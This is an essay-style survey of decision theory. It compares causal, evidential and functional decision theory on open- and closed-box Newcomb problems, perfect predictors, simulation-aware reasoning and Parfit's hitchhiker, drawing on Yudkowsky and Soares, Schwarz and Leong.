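The argument from precommitment begins with the claim that Carl and Eve would both bind themselves to one-box if they could do so before the predictor studied them. Going by the table, a binding promise would be worth up to $979,010 to either of them. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, the argument goes, it is rational to behave predictably as though you had. You then avoid the cost of binding yourself and need no advance warning.

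A causal theorist can reply that a promise made early enough causes the predictor to fill the box, while one-boxing in front of a full box only causes the loss of $1,000. On this view, a person can be right to make the promise, but also right to take both boxes if they missed the chance to make it. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the causal theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce accept that it can be rational to want one thing beforehand and do another when the time comes. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather keep the word "rational" for a way of deciding that its followers would not want to replace. Carl's way of deciding does not meet that standard, because he would replace it at the first opportunity, at least for problems that have not yet begun.

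They also use precommitment to separate Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. If Carl could make binding promises, he would promise to one-box, because that makes the million more likely, but he would not promise never to smoke, because that does nothing for his health. So even a causal theorist has to admit that the predictor and the lesion are different. This weakens Nozick's analogy with inherited disease, but it supports one-boxing only if a difference in which promises are worth making is also a difference in which acts are worth doing.

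The argument from the value of information applies mainly to Eve. Economists generally hold that a rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something, since they can ignore it. Eve one-boxes when she can't see the contents, for an expected $990,000, and two-boxes when she can, for an expected $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. The blindfold helps only if the predictor knows about it and forecasts what Eve will do while wearing it. It wouldn't help if the predictor still went by what Eve would do on seeing a full box.

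Carl can easily reply that he takes both boxes with or without a blindfold, so he wouldn't pay anything for one. Eve has a harder time replying. She can say that she is hurt because the predictor knows how she will react to the information, and that people often do better when others know they are uninformed. That explains why she loses the money, but not why she couldn't look into the box and then act as she would have acted blindfolded, as Fiona does.

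The third argument is that people who follow FDT get more money, because they nearly always find a full box, while those who follow CDT or EDT nearly always find an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that everyone, whatever theory they hold, should be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide books containing the correct theory of rationality from their children. In their view, the other two arguments are persuasive because of this one.

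Defenders of two-boxing can give the same reply here that Gibbard and Harper gave about the closed box, that the predictor rewards irrationality. Each one-boxer who finds the million still throws away $1,000. The table at the start of this section supports this, since the two-boxer does at least as well in every column except the average.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a sufficiently contrived problem can reward any bad theory. For example, a predictor could pay a fortune only to people who always take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But we have other reasons to think that choosing alphabetically is foolish. If a causal theorist responds to a new theory on which one-boxing is rational by calling one-boxing irrational, they assume what they have to prove.

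They also deny that dominance gives the causal theorist independent support. To compare acts column by column, we have to imagine Carl's act changing while the predictor's accurate model of him stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. If we instead hold fixed the link between the function and the prediction, one-boxing dominates. They conclude that every theory has its own notion of dominance.

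This is a good reply to someone who treats dominance as a neutral standard, but average earnings are not neutral either. An average over 100 games includes games in which the box is empty, and the dispute is about whether those games still matter to someone who sees a full box.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does best in "fair" problems, meaning those in which the chooser has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how the chooser behaves in the problem at hand. They say Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why people one-box as long as they do it predictably. They don't claim that FDT makes people richer in every problem, since a mind reader could pay a million dollars only to followers of EDT, and Fiona would get nothing. When they wrote the paper, they had not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in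 which FDT loses to a rival.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't make this definition precise, and give an example to show why. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes everyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while Carl and Eve may win. The game is fair by the definition, because the punishment depends only on what people do, but it is obviously rigged against Fiona. A better test might compare Fiona's result with Carl's in a matching game that uses a copy of Carl, but Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear how to construct such games in a principled way.

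The open box raises another difficulty for the definition of a fair problem. A would-be two-boxer usually finds an empty box, takes the thousand dollars and leaves, exactly as Fiona does when the predictor misjudges her. The two-boxer has lost a million dollars because of what they would have done in a situation they never reached. The problem is fair only if "behavior" includes what someone would have done. Someone who thinks we should judge people by their policies will find this natural, but a causal theorist can object that it makes the definition favor theories that rank policies.

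### A simulated population

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares CDT and FDT in a simulated competition, which avoids arguing about rationality. Half of the 3,000 simulated choosers followed CDT and half followed FDT. Each played the open-box problem 100 times per generation against a predictor who was right 99% of the time. The large prize was 10,000 and the small one 1,000.

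After each generation, 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died. Choosers who had earned more were more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. A further 0.1% switched to a random type. FDT's followers took over within the run's 100 generations. Even when everyone started as a follower of CDT, the population after 200 generations was much like the one at the end of the first run.

This is unsurprising given the payoffs. On average, a one-boxer earns 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910 per game, and a two-boxer earns 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. A type that earns nine times as much will spread under any rule that rewards earnings.

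Topper then ran six simulations of 500 generations, with random prizes of up to 1,000,000 and random accuracies between 50% and 100%. FDT's followers dominated in three of them, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. FDT did not lose the other three. One-boxing earns more when accuracy exceeds H / (2H − L), where H is the large prize and L the small one, so the predictor has to be almost perfect when L is nearly as large as H. Below that threshold, FDT's followers also take both boxes, and the two types earn the same. If the prizes are independent random draws, with the larger serving as H, one-boxing should earn more in about 61% of cases, so three runs out of six is roughly what we'd expect.

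Topper left out EDT because he considers it flawed and unpopular. He also included no one who follows CDT but makes binding promises in advance. More importantly, the simulation measures average earnings over many games, and causal theorists already agree that one-boxers earn more on that measure. Topper hoped to settle the matter empirically rather than by philosophical argument, but his program shows which disposition spreads when predictors reward it, which nobody disputed.

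### Where the predictor's accuracy comes from

All these calculations treat the predictor's accuracy as a single number, and they assume that the prediction would have been different if the chooser had used a different way of deciding. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) examines that assumption for the closed box. Sjölander complains that philosophers call one theory better than another without saying what they are measuring. He measures a theory by the average payoff that would result if a policymaker could make everybody follow it, for example through education.

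He represents a person's decision theory as a variable in a causal model, with an arrow from it to the prediction. Let Δ be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. If people's beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT's followers to one-box, CDT does better only when

Δ < small sum / large sum

With the usual prizes, the ratio is 1/1,000. So EDT does better if switching people to it raises the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

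The size of Δ depends on what evidence the predictor uses. If she goes by age, sex and education, teaching a person a new theory today won't change her prediction, however accurate she has been, and her accuracy will fall. If she goes by eye movements, body language or brain activity, the new theory might affect her evidence. So we can't work out Δ from a record of 99% accuracy. Sjölander's policymaker also acts before the prediction, when Carl would gladly change his ways, so we can't use the measure to decide what Carl should do once he sees the million.

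Neal describes how a predictor could use ordinary statistics. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would one-box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55% would. The predictor can always predict one-boxing for the smaller group and predict it at random about 14% of the time for the larger one. She would then correctly predict the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

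There is a little evidence that people are this predictable. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a closed-box problem with small stakes and told them, falsely, that a computer program had predicted their choices. Of the 40, 65% took one box. The experimenters afterwards found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from the participants' earlier answers. Neal points out that this figure is probably too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

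An accuracy of 77% is far above the 50.03% threshold, yet Fiona should probably take both boxes if a predictor like this shows her a million. The predictor doesn't model Fiona's reasoning but uses a table of how people in Fiona's group have behaved. We have no reason to think the table would be different if Fiona's decision function had a different output, unless most of the group decide as she does, because then the table would depend on the function they share. So the threshold applies only when the predictor gets her accuracy by modelling how the chooser decides.

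Neal thinks a predictor with near-perfect accuracy would have to simulate the chooser. If a mind depends on what a system does and not on what it is made of, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that they were simulated. He argues that even a follower of CDT should then one-box, because they may be the simulated person, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

Neal makes this argument about a closed box, but it seems to carry over to an open one. To learn how you would respond to a full box, the predictor has to show your simulated counterpart a full box. So when you see the million, there is some probability s that you are the simulation. If you are, and you care about the real person's money, taking both boxes costs that person at least $999,000. If you are the real person, taking both gains you $1,000. One-boxing therefore causes the better result on average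 whenever s is above one in a thousand.

Carl and Fiona would therefore often agree. Both take everything when the predictor relies on statistics about groups, and both may leave the thousand dollars behind when the predictor runs a full simulation. They clearly disagree when the predictor models how a person decides without creating anyone who might be that person.

### Whether two processes compute the same function

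For those predictors, FDT's followers need to know whether the predictor's model computes the same function as the chooser. The philosopher William MacAskill objected in 2019 that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function. If he is right, there may be no fact about what Fiona should do.

Part of this worry is about symbols. Suppose the predictor's notes on you end in either a tick or a cross. If a tick stands for one-boxing, her notes compute your function, and if it stands for two-boxing, they compute the opposite. The marks alone don't determine which reading is right, but her actions do, because she puts a million dollars in the box after writing a tick. The full box goes with your one-boxing however we label her marks. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that they refer to a shared function only to simplify the explanation, and take no position on what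 kind of thing a computation is.

The objection is more serious when two processes match imperfectly. Suppose a calculator gets one sum in a hundred wrong. We can describe it as adding with occasional errors, or as perfectly computing a function that differs slightly from addition. Both descriptions fit everything it does. Similarly, we can describe a predictor who is right 99% of the time as computing Fiona's function with errors, or as computing a different function whose outputs usually agree with Fiona's.

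Fiona's choice depends on how she describes the predictor. If the predictor computes her function with errors, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. If the predictor computes a different function, Fiona's output does not affect the prediction, and she gets $1,000 more by two-boxing whenever the box is full.

Yudkowsky and Soares have no rule for choosing between these descriptions. Their formula requires someone to supply the graph, and they say working out such graphs from observation may be the largest open problem for FDT. Topper also calls it the largest. Pearl's methods can recover causal arrows from data, but nobody has a comparable method for arrows that run from a mathematical function.

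Sjölander's model suggests asking instead whether the prediction would have been different if someone had trained Fiona to decide differently before the predictor studied her. That is an ordinary causal question, and an experiment could answer it without anyone deciding which function is which. The test distinguishes a predictor who studies how Fiona reasons from one who only checks her date of birth. It would not cover the calculators on opposite sides of the universe, but it may be enough for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor there always examines the chooser or the chooser's history.

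However, the substitute creates a problem for FDT. It implies that Fiona was better off being a one-boxer when the predictor studied her. Carl never disputed that, but he denies that it gives her a reason to leave the thousand dollars now. To answer him, Yudkowsky and Soares need Fiona's present choice and the earlier prediction to be outputs of the same function, and MacAskill questions whether they are.

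## An open box and a predictor who is never wrong

If the predictor never errs, no two-boxer ever finds the million. Chris Leong, who has written a series of posts on this problem for the discussion site LessWrong, argues in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) that it then makes no strict sense to ask what you should do on seeing the million. The trouble comes from four statements:

- You see a million dollars in the big box.
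- The million is there only if the predictor expected you to one-box on seeing it.
- The predictor is never wrong.
- You take both boxes.

Any three of these can be true together, but all four can't.

One-boxers run into the contradiction as well. Suppose you see the million and are about to leave the thousand dollars behind. To check that you are choosing well, you compare this with taking both boxes, which adds the fourth statement to three that are already true. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, as Leong points out about a similar problem in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018). You could therefore conclude that you would leave with $1,001,000 if you took both boxes, and also that you would leave with nothing.

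To get a useful answer, you have to set aside one of the statements while you imagine taking both boxes. Followers of CDT and FDT set aside different statements, and followers of EDT can't imagine taking both boxes.

### What Carl, Eve and Fiona imagine

When Carl, who follows CDT, imagines taking both boxes, he assumes the million is still in its box. He therefore has to imagine that a predictor who is never wrong was wrong about him. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that in Carl's hypotheticals perfect predictors "inexplicably falter exactly when Carl makes his current decision".

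Carl never faces a full box. He finds an empty one, and neither act would then make the predictor wrong, because she only predicted what he would do if the box were full. The impossibility is harder for him to avoid in the closed-box problem. After taking both boxes and winning $1,000, he will say that he would have left with nothing if he had taken only one, which could have happened only if the predictor had made a mistake.

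Eve, who follows EDT, can't evaluate taking both boxes when the big one is full, because with a perfect predictor that combination has probability zero. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's convention, she skips acts she can't evaluate, which leaves only one-boxing. The predictor foresees this and fills the box, so Eve gets a million.

This works only if the chance of error is exactly zero. If the chance is any higher and Eve gives two-boxing some probability, she would take both boxes when both are full, and the predictor foresees that too. The table gives average winnings to the nearest dollar. All three choosers take both boxes when the big one is empty.

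| Predictor's chance of error | Carl (CDT) | Eve (EDT) | Fiona (FDT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,100 | $1,100 | $999,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,001 | $1,001 | $999,999 |
| None | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Eve's winnings jump by almost a million dollars between the last two rows, though her preferences and decision rule are the same in both. It would be odd to count this in favor of EDT, because at zero error she never compares the two acts and would leave the smaller box behind even if it held ten million dollars.

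The convention also requires Eve to start with some doubt about what she would do. If she is certain beforehand that she would take both boxes on seeing them full, she assigns probability zero to a full box, and neither act has a defined value given that she sees one.

Fiona, who follows FDT, trusts the predictor and disregards the million she sees. When she supposes that her decision function returns "two-box" on seeing a full box, the box is now empty in every case she considers, instead of 99% of them. She therefore values two-boxing on seeing a full box at $1,000, the amount she would get if the box were empty.

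So Fiona evaluates taking everything from two full boxes by considering only cases in which she doesn't do it. Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, objects to the same feature of the theory in *On Functional Decision Theory*, using a case of blackmail. He says that in ordinary English it is trivially true that if you did something, you would do it. He therefore thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should stop describing Fiona as asking what would happen if she performed an act, since she is asking what would happen if FDT recommended it.

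### Whether the difference is only practical

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Carl's and Fiona's hypotheticals both contain impossibilities. Carl imagines a wrong prediction, and Fiona imagines seeing something other than what she actually sees. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the only difference is a practical one", which is that Fiona gets rich.

Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success, since among people who see the million, those who follow CDT get $1,000 more. He is right about the case he has in mind, where the predictor is very reliable but may still be wrong. With a perfect predictor, his comparison doesn't apply to anybody, because everyone who sees the million leaves with exactly a million. Everyone who would have taken both boxes leaves with $1,000 or, if contrary, with nothing. Schwarz adds that followers of CDT also do better at an empty box, but under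 Yudkowsky and Soares's filling rule, Fiona takes the thousand dollars there too, so they tie.

The practical claim is therefore stronger when the predictor is perfect than when it is fallible. Carl can still say that a one-boxer passes up $1,000, but only by imagining a mistake that the perfect predictor never makes.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe another case in which imagining such mistakes is costly. In an old story, a man meets Death in Damascus, hears that Death will come for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death had expected to find him. Suppose Fiona is in his place, Death predicts perfectly where she will be, surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing costs $1,000. She sees that she will die in either city, so she stays and saves the $1,000.

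Carl treats Death's whereabouts as independent of his own. If he expects to stay, fleeing looks better, and if he expects to flee, staying looks better. Using a procedure that James Joyce recommends, he can settle at 50.05% confidence that he will stay, where the two options look equally good. He then chooses as though he had about an even chance of surviving, although he knows he has none. If he could pay $1 to decide by a truly random coin that even Death can't predict, he would have a real 50% chance of survival. Carl declines the coin because in his hypothetical reasoning he already has about that chance. Accepting it wouldn't require him to ignore anything he has seen, so the usual defense of two-boxing at a full box doesn't help him.

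Schwarz argues that FDT also does badly in some cases. In one, you are deciding whether to have a child, which you know would make you miserable. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So Fiona, who follows FDT, has the child and ends up with a much worse life than Carl, who follows causal decision theory and decides against it.

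Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this problem isn't fair in their sense, because your existence depends on what your father did. But Fiona takes his choice into account only because she regards it as an output of the same function as hers, which makes it awkward for her defenders to call it somebody else's behavior.

The two impossibilities also differ in kind. If we make the predictor fallible, Carl is imagining something that could happen, but Fiona's supposition is still counterpossible.

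Schwarz says that we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions. Yudkowsky and Soares find reassurance in the way mathematicians reason about false conjectures, but Schwarz thinks it counts against them. A mathematician who supposes that there is a largest prime number accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction, and then rejects the supposition. If Fiona reasoned like that, she would have to accept that if her function returned "two-box", the box would be empty, would contain a million, and would contain a round square. If she instead stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, her degrees of belief no longer obey the laws of probability.

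Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT has an analogous problem. In a deterministic world only one act is physically possible for Carl, yet he imagines several and picks the best. Fiona does the same with the outputs of her function. They conclude that any principled objection to the claim that she "controls" a function would apply equally to the claim that he controls his act.

Both have to imagine things that don't happen, but the two tasks may not be equally hard. We can describe a consistent world with a slightly different past in which Carl acts otherwise, but no consistent world contains the same function with a different output.

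### When only one act is possible

The quickest way to resolve the inconsistency is to keep the first three statements and reject the fourth. If you see the million, you can infer that the predictor expected you to one-box, and therefore that you will. In *Reference Post* (2020), Leong calls this the "Triviality Perspective". On this view, you should one-box because you can't do anything else, so we learn very little about decision theory.

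This correctly predicts what anyone looking at the million will do. It doesn't help people who haven't looked yet, because whether they will see the million depends on what they would do if they saw it. It also applies far too widely, because if we specify a chooser and their surroundings in every detail, only one act fits the description, even when the choice is between $5 and $10.

A commenter on Leong's 2019 post described a case where this reasoning does badly. A perfect predictor works out which meals you would eat if she served them, and cooks one of those. If there is nothing you would eat, she might serve nothing. If she brings you a meal you dislike, you can infer that you will eat it, so there seems to be nothing to decide. But she never serves such meals to people who would refuse them. The commenter concluded that what you would do has consequences, even where doing it would contradict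 what you know.

Leong replied that if we allow acts that contradict the description, we have no way to tell which of them count as options. The commenter answered that the chooser's decision procedure determines the options. A robot has a fixed set of possible actions, and it can consider each of them even if it can predict which one it will take. The hard part is working out what would follow from an act you know you won't take.

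Carl and Fiona agree that their options at a full box are one-boxing and two-boxing, but they disagree about what would happen if they two-boxed. This disagreement seems to be what needs explaining.

### A very small chance of error

We could instead give up the third statement, but only slightly. Leong's 2018 post describes a predictor who draws a random number from 1 to 10,000. His example is about a driver deciding whom to rescue, but it adapts easily to the open box. If the number is 1, the predictor fills the box whatever you would do, and otherwise she predicts perfectly. Even if she draws 120, we can imagine that she drew 1 and ask what a two-boxer would do then. Two-boxers average $1,100 a game, while one-boxers always get $1 million.

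We could then shrink the chance of error toward zero and treat the answer we approach as the answer for a perfect predictor. This works for Carl and Fiona, who make the same choice at every error rate and whose winnings approach the figures in the last row of the table. It doesn't work for Eve, because she takes both boxes at every error rate above zero but only one at zero.

Eve's jump comes from a convention, but Leong's objection to the method is more general. People may understandably want to act differently with a perfect predictor than with one who makes very few errors. Someone might reason that a visible million could be a lucky mistake only if the predictor can make mistakes. They would then take both boxes if there was any chance of error, and one box if there was none. A perfect predictor could easily forecast this policy, but taking the limit as the chance of error goes to zero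 would wrongly suggest that they take both boxes with a perfect predictor too.

It also matters whether the error is the predictor's or yours. Suppose the predictor is perfect, but your hand occasionally slips and picks up the second box. She foresees the slips too, so they never happen in front of a full box, and the contradiction remains.

A small error can also mislead Eve, as Yudkowsky and Soares show with a choice that involves no predictor. She can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses her choice, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If she nearly always takes $1, taking $100 is a sign that a ray has hit her and that she will lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1.

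Eve can assign a value to taking $100 because a cosmic ray might make her do it, but that value only covers cases where something has gone wrong. In the open-box problem, two-boxing when the box is full is also a sign that something has gone wrong, because the predictor has made a mistake. Eve's calculation is harmless in that problem only because the mistake costs her no money.

### Forgetting what is in the box

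Imagining a different chooser is one way to avoid supposing false mathematics. Schwarz asks why Fiona doesn't suppose that she is the kind of person who takes both boxes, since such people exist. Leong suggests replacing her decision function with a similar one that returns "two-box", both in her and in every process linked to her decision.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which Fiona asks what would happen if she used a different function, but they saw no advantage in it. The predictor forecasts Fiona's actual function, so she would still have to ask what the predictor would do if that function behaved differently. This objection applies if we change the function in Fiona alone. If we instead imagine that someone with a different function played from the start, the predictor studies that person and forecasts them correctly, and no mathematical fact has to be false.

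That other person still can't look at a full box and take both. So in his 2019 post Leong also erases your knowledge that the box is full and considers how people fare whatever they see inside. Some see a full box, take only that box and leave with $1,000,000. Others see an empty box, take both and leave with $1,000. Both cases are consistent, and one-boxing is better.

Leong's two groups leave out contrary choosers, who get nothing. To include them we have to compare policies.

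Leong himself turns to policies when more choices follow the first. Suppose that after one-boxing you can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing between nothing and $10 million. If you erase everything about how you decide, you also erase the fact that you prefer more money. Two-boxers could then finish with either $1,000 or $10,001,000, so we can't say what two-boxing is worth. Leong therefore treats all the choices as one policy, and the best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

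The commenter who described the dinner also had doubts about erasure. We could erase many different things, and someone who knows which to erase has already solved most of the problem. A theorist also does the erasing from outside the problem, and a chooser inside it doesn't have that help. Leong answered that he wanted to start with the outside view, and would be happy just to have a clear standard for judging whether someone had decided well.

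Carl has a simpler complaint. The full box is his whole reason for expecting $1,001,000, and Leong is asking him to forget it.

### Seeing the million, or being simulated seeing it

Leong came to think that forgetting was the wrong way to put it. Later in 2019 he proposed weakening the first statement instead of deleting it. "You see a million" becomes "you see a million, or the predictor simulates you seeing it". Two-boxers can satisfy the weaker statement without finding a full box. In every consistent case, you then either see a full box and one-box, which is the best outcome, or see an empty box and take one or both boxes.

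This gives the same answer as erasure, and Leong accepts that in one sense it is the same fix, since we already knew the predictor was simulating you. He prefers it because it is easier to defend as a reading of the original problem. People who discuss the open box usually allow, without saying so, that the predictor may be considering someone who will never see the box full.

He doesn't think mathematics can determine which statement to weaken, and he regards the choice as largely a matter of social convention. *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* (2019) traces this to how we write such problems down. Some statements seem to describe only the actual world, some seem to cover imagined alternatives as well, and some are ambiguous.

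This fits the dispute between Carl and Fiona well. Carl takes "the predictor is never wrong" to describe what actually happens, so it needn't hold in the alternatives he imagines. Fiona thinks it holds in those alternatives too, and takes "you see a million" to describe only the actual world.

But calling the choice a convention doesn't end the dispute. Carl could agree to use Fiona's wording and still think that someone in front of a million dollars should take everything. They disagree about which imagined alternatives should guide a choice, and the two answers lead to very different winnings.

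Another commenter thought the matter was simpler and wrote a short Haskell program to show that two-boxing is a consistent outcome. Such a program needs only two parts. The chooser takes "full" or "empty" as input and returns an act. The predictor runs the chooser on "full" and fills the box if the result is "one-box". If the chooser always two-boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty and the chooser takes both boxes and gets $1,000, with no contradiction. The commenter said the program contained all the premises and asked Leong which of them he rejected.

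Leong replied that a valid proof can have a false premise, so someone has to show that the program represents the right problem. People normally state the problem as "you see a full box", and the program replaces that statement with what the chooser returns for a particular input. Leong accepted the replacement but wanted a justification for it, and the commenter then agreed that they had no real dispute.

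The program determines what each policy earns. Carl accepts those figures, but he can't tell from them whether to choose a policy or an act.

### The chooser who may be the simulation

If the predictor simulates people in enough detail, you might take Leong's weakened statement literally. When you see a million, for all you know you are the simulated person. Neal argued that even followers of CDT should one-box for this reason. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post by a mathematics student who arrived at the idea independently, works through the closed-box version.

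The student supposes that you think it 50% likely that you are the simulation, and that you treat the simulated and the real chooser as two people. Whichever you are, you think the other equally likely to take one box or two. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If you are real, the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and nothing you do changes it. The averages for the real person's winnings are then:

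- one-boxing: ½ × $1,000,500 + ½ × $500,000 = $750,250
- two-boxing: ½ × $500 + ½ × $501,000 = $250,750

For the open box, the argument works even if the probability s that you are the simulation is far below 50%. If you care about the real person's money, one-boxing is better whenever s is above 0.1%.

With a perfect predictor who simulates you once, s should be much higher. If you would two-box, your simulation sees a full box and the real you never does, so if you see the million, you can be sure you are the simulation. If you would one-box, both you and your simulation see the million, and s is about a half. Whatever Carl expects to do, he should think he is at least as likely as not to be the simulation, so he should leave the thousand dollars.

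Some commenters on the student's post objected that this isn't CDT any more, because it lets a choice affect an earlier prediction. The student answered by listing the events in order. The predictor scans the real person and runs the simulation, the simulated person chooses, the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and then the real person chooses. Each cause comes before its effect. The only unusual thing is that choosers don't know whether they are the real person or the simulated one. A defender of the argument compared this to knowing that you are descended from a famous person without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

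An honest predictor can't help by assuring you that you are the real person. To forecast your response, she would have to give the simulated person the same assurance, which would be false.

The assumption that the simulated person cares about the real person's money is harder to defend, and the student admits that the argument may fail there. An accurate simulation of a selfish person is also selfish. If each wants money only for themselves, the simulated person has no reason to leave the thousand dollars, and the real person finds an empty box.

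The student also claims that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, because you could use any process in your brain that the predictor couldn't model to make an unpredictable choice. But not everyone will try that, and Nozick's predictor leaves the box empty for anyone she expects to choose at random. So she can be right about the people she actually plays without modelling every process in their heads.

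Leong objects that the predictor may only need to simulate the parts of your mind that deal with decision problems, not everything that makes you who you are. She might not need a simulation at all if she can work out your choice by high-level reasoning. Leong also suggests that a simulation could match all your decisions while having the opposite goals and pursuing them irrationally.

One of Leong's commenters replied that there is no sharp line between a person and a simulation, since we could replace someone's neurons with tiny machines one at a time. On this view, decision theory can't have separate rules for the two. Leong compared the case to selling a CD with a forged autograph. Even if the forgery matches the real signature atom for atom, the seller has lied about who signed it. Leong accepts that the line may be blurred, and denies only that every simulation of you is automatically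 you.

Because the threshold is so low, Leong's doubt has to be very strong to change what Carl does. Suppose Carl thinks there is only a 1% chance that the predictor simulated him in full, and that if she did, he is equally likely to be the real Carl or the simulated one. Then s is 0.5%, five times what the argument needs, and he should one-box. But we can also stipulate that the predictor simulates nobody and predicts by reasoning about Carl's decision rule. Then s is zero, so Carl would take both boxes if he saw the million, and the predictor therefore leaves the big box empty.

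## Parfit's hitchhiker and the response to an impossible observation

You are stranded in a desert and will die unless someone picks you up. A driver stops. She will take you to town if and only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine once you arrive. She is very good at reading people, but she can't make you pay. Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to you. Once you are in town, should you pay?

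Derek Parfit described the original case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His traveller promises a stranger a reward for a ride home and is "transparent", by which Parfit means unable to lie convincingly. A traveller who always does what is best for themselves won't pay after the ride and can't hide this, so the stranger drives on. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to turn yourself into someone who will act irrationally. Causal decision theorists make a similar claim about promising to one-box.

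The case matches the open-box problem almost step for step:

| Open box | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| The predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a full box | The driver forecasts what you would do on reaching town |
| If she expects one-boxing, she puts in $1,000,000 | If she expects payment, she gives you a ride worth $1,000,000 |
| You see the million | You find yourself in town |
| Taking one box costs you $1,000 | Paying costs you $1,000 |
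| At an empty box you can still take $1,000 | In the desert you have nothing left to choose |

The payoffs also match once we add $1,000 to each. Paying in town leaves you with $999,000, keeping the money leaves you with $1,000,000, and staying in the desert leaves you with nothing. Adding $1,000 gives the payoffs for one-boxing at a full box, two-boxing at a full box, and taking the thousand from an empty one. With a driver who is right 99 times in 100, people who would pay end up with $989,010 on average, and people who wouldn't end up with $10,000. The gap is $979,010, the same as for the boxes.

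The hitchhiker problem is simpler because you make no choice in the desert, as the last row of the table shows. There are only two policies, paying in town and not paying, so nobody can be contrary.

### Whether gratitude explains the difference

Many people who would take both boxes would pay the driver. Leong remarks in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that LessWrong readers generally agree you ought to pay. Since the two problems have the same structure, something other than structure must explain the different reactions.

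Gratitude is an obvious possible reason why someone might pay the driver but not leave $1,000 in an open box. The driver has saved your life, you may have promised to pay her, and she will be $1,000 poorer if you don't, whereas nobody is expecting the money in the box.

But if you care about repaying the driver, the payoffs should include that. Suppose you would feel worse about cheating her than about losing $1,000. Then paying has better effects even once you are in town, and Carl, who follows CDT, would pay for that reason. The driver would foresee this and rescue him, so the problem would no longer distinguish the theories.

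We can remove gratitude as a reason to pay by changing what the driver wants. Suppose she asks for no promise and no money, but rescues only people who would burn $1,000 in an empty street after she has driven off. Burning it does her no good, so gratitude gives you no reason to do it. Someone who would pay the first driver but wouldn't burn the money for the second can consistently take both boxes. If you would burn the money, you need some other reason, and it will probably also be a reason to take only the full box.

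We can also add gratitude as a motive in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor had supplied the million from her own savings and got back whatever you left, some two-boxers would presumably leave her the thousand.

Where each story begins may also matter. The hitchhiker's story begins in the desert, where you would gladly commit to paying, and you still remember this in town. The open-box story usually begins with the million already visible. If it began the day before the predictor studied you, one-boxing might look more like sticking to a plan.

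### What a perfect driver predicts

Now suppose the driver is never wrong. Carl wouldn't pay, so he never reaches town. But to decide whether to pick him up, she has to work out what he would do in town, and a description in which a predictor who is never wrong has brought Carl there contradicts itself. The Alignment Forum wiki article *Perfect Predictor* points out that it is then unclear what she is predicting.

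The driver might ask only whether it is coherent for Carl to be in town, and rescue him if it is. Leong finds it hard to say what it means for a person to be unable to coherently be somewhere. Carl's resolve not to pay would concern an impossible situation, and it isn't obvious that such a resolve is about anything. Since everything follows from a contradiction, all impossible situations are logically equivalent. A chooser who responded to the situations themselves would therefore have to respond to all of them in the same way, whether they involved a driver or a box.

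Leong's solution separates a situation from the input that describes it. If a machine reads the dates on tickets, you can feed it a ticket dated 30 February even though there is no such day, and it will accept the ticket, reject it or jam. Similarly, Carl's decision procedure can receive the information that he is in town even though he can't be, and it will return something.

His formal version uses a payment of $50 and starts with three models of the world. Each leaves blank whatever depends on how the hitchhiker decides:

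1. The hitchhiker is in the desert and has met the driver, whose prediction is still blank.
2. The hitchhiker is in town, because the driver predicted payment. The act is blank, and paying would cost $50.
3. The hitchhiker is still in the desert, because the driver predicted no payment, and has lost $1,000,000.

There are also three sequences of observations. In o₁, the hitchhiker learns the rules and sees the desert. In o₂ the hitchhiker then sees the town, and in o₃ sees the desert again. Leong counts the rules as an observation, as if an oracle had announced them, so that the input contains everything the hitchhiker needs to know.

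A fixed procedure f maps each sequence to the number of the matching model, so f(o₁) = 1, f(o₂) = 2 and f(o₃) = 3. The decision procedure receives only this number, which can't be inconsistent with a particular hitchhiker the way a model of the world can.

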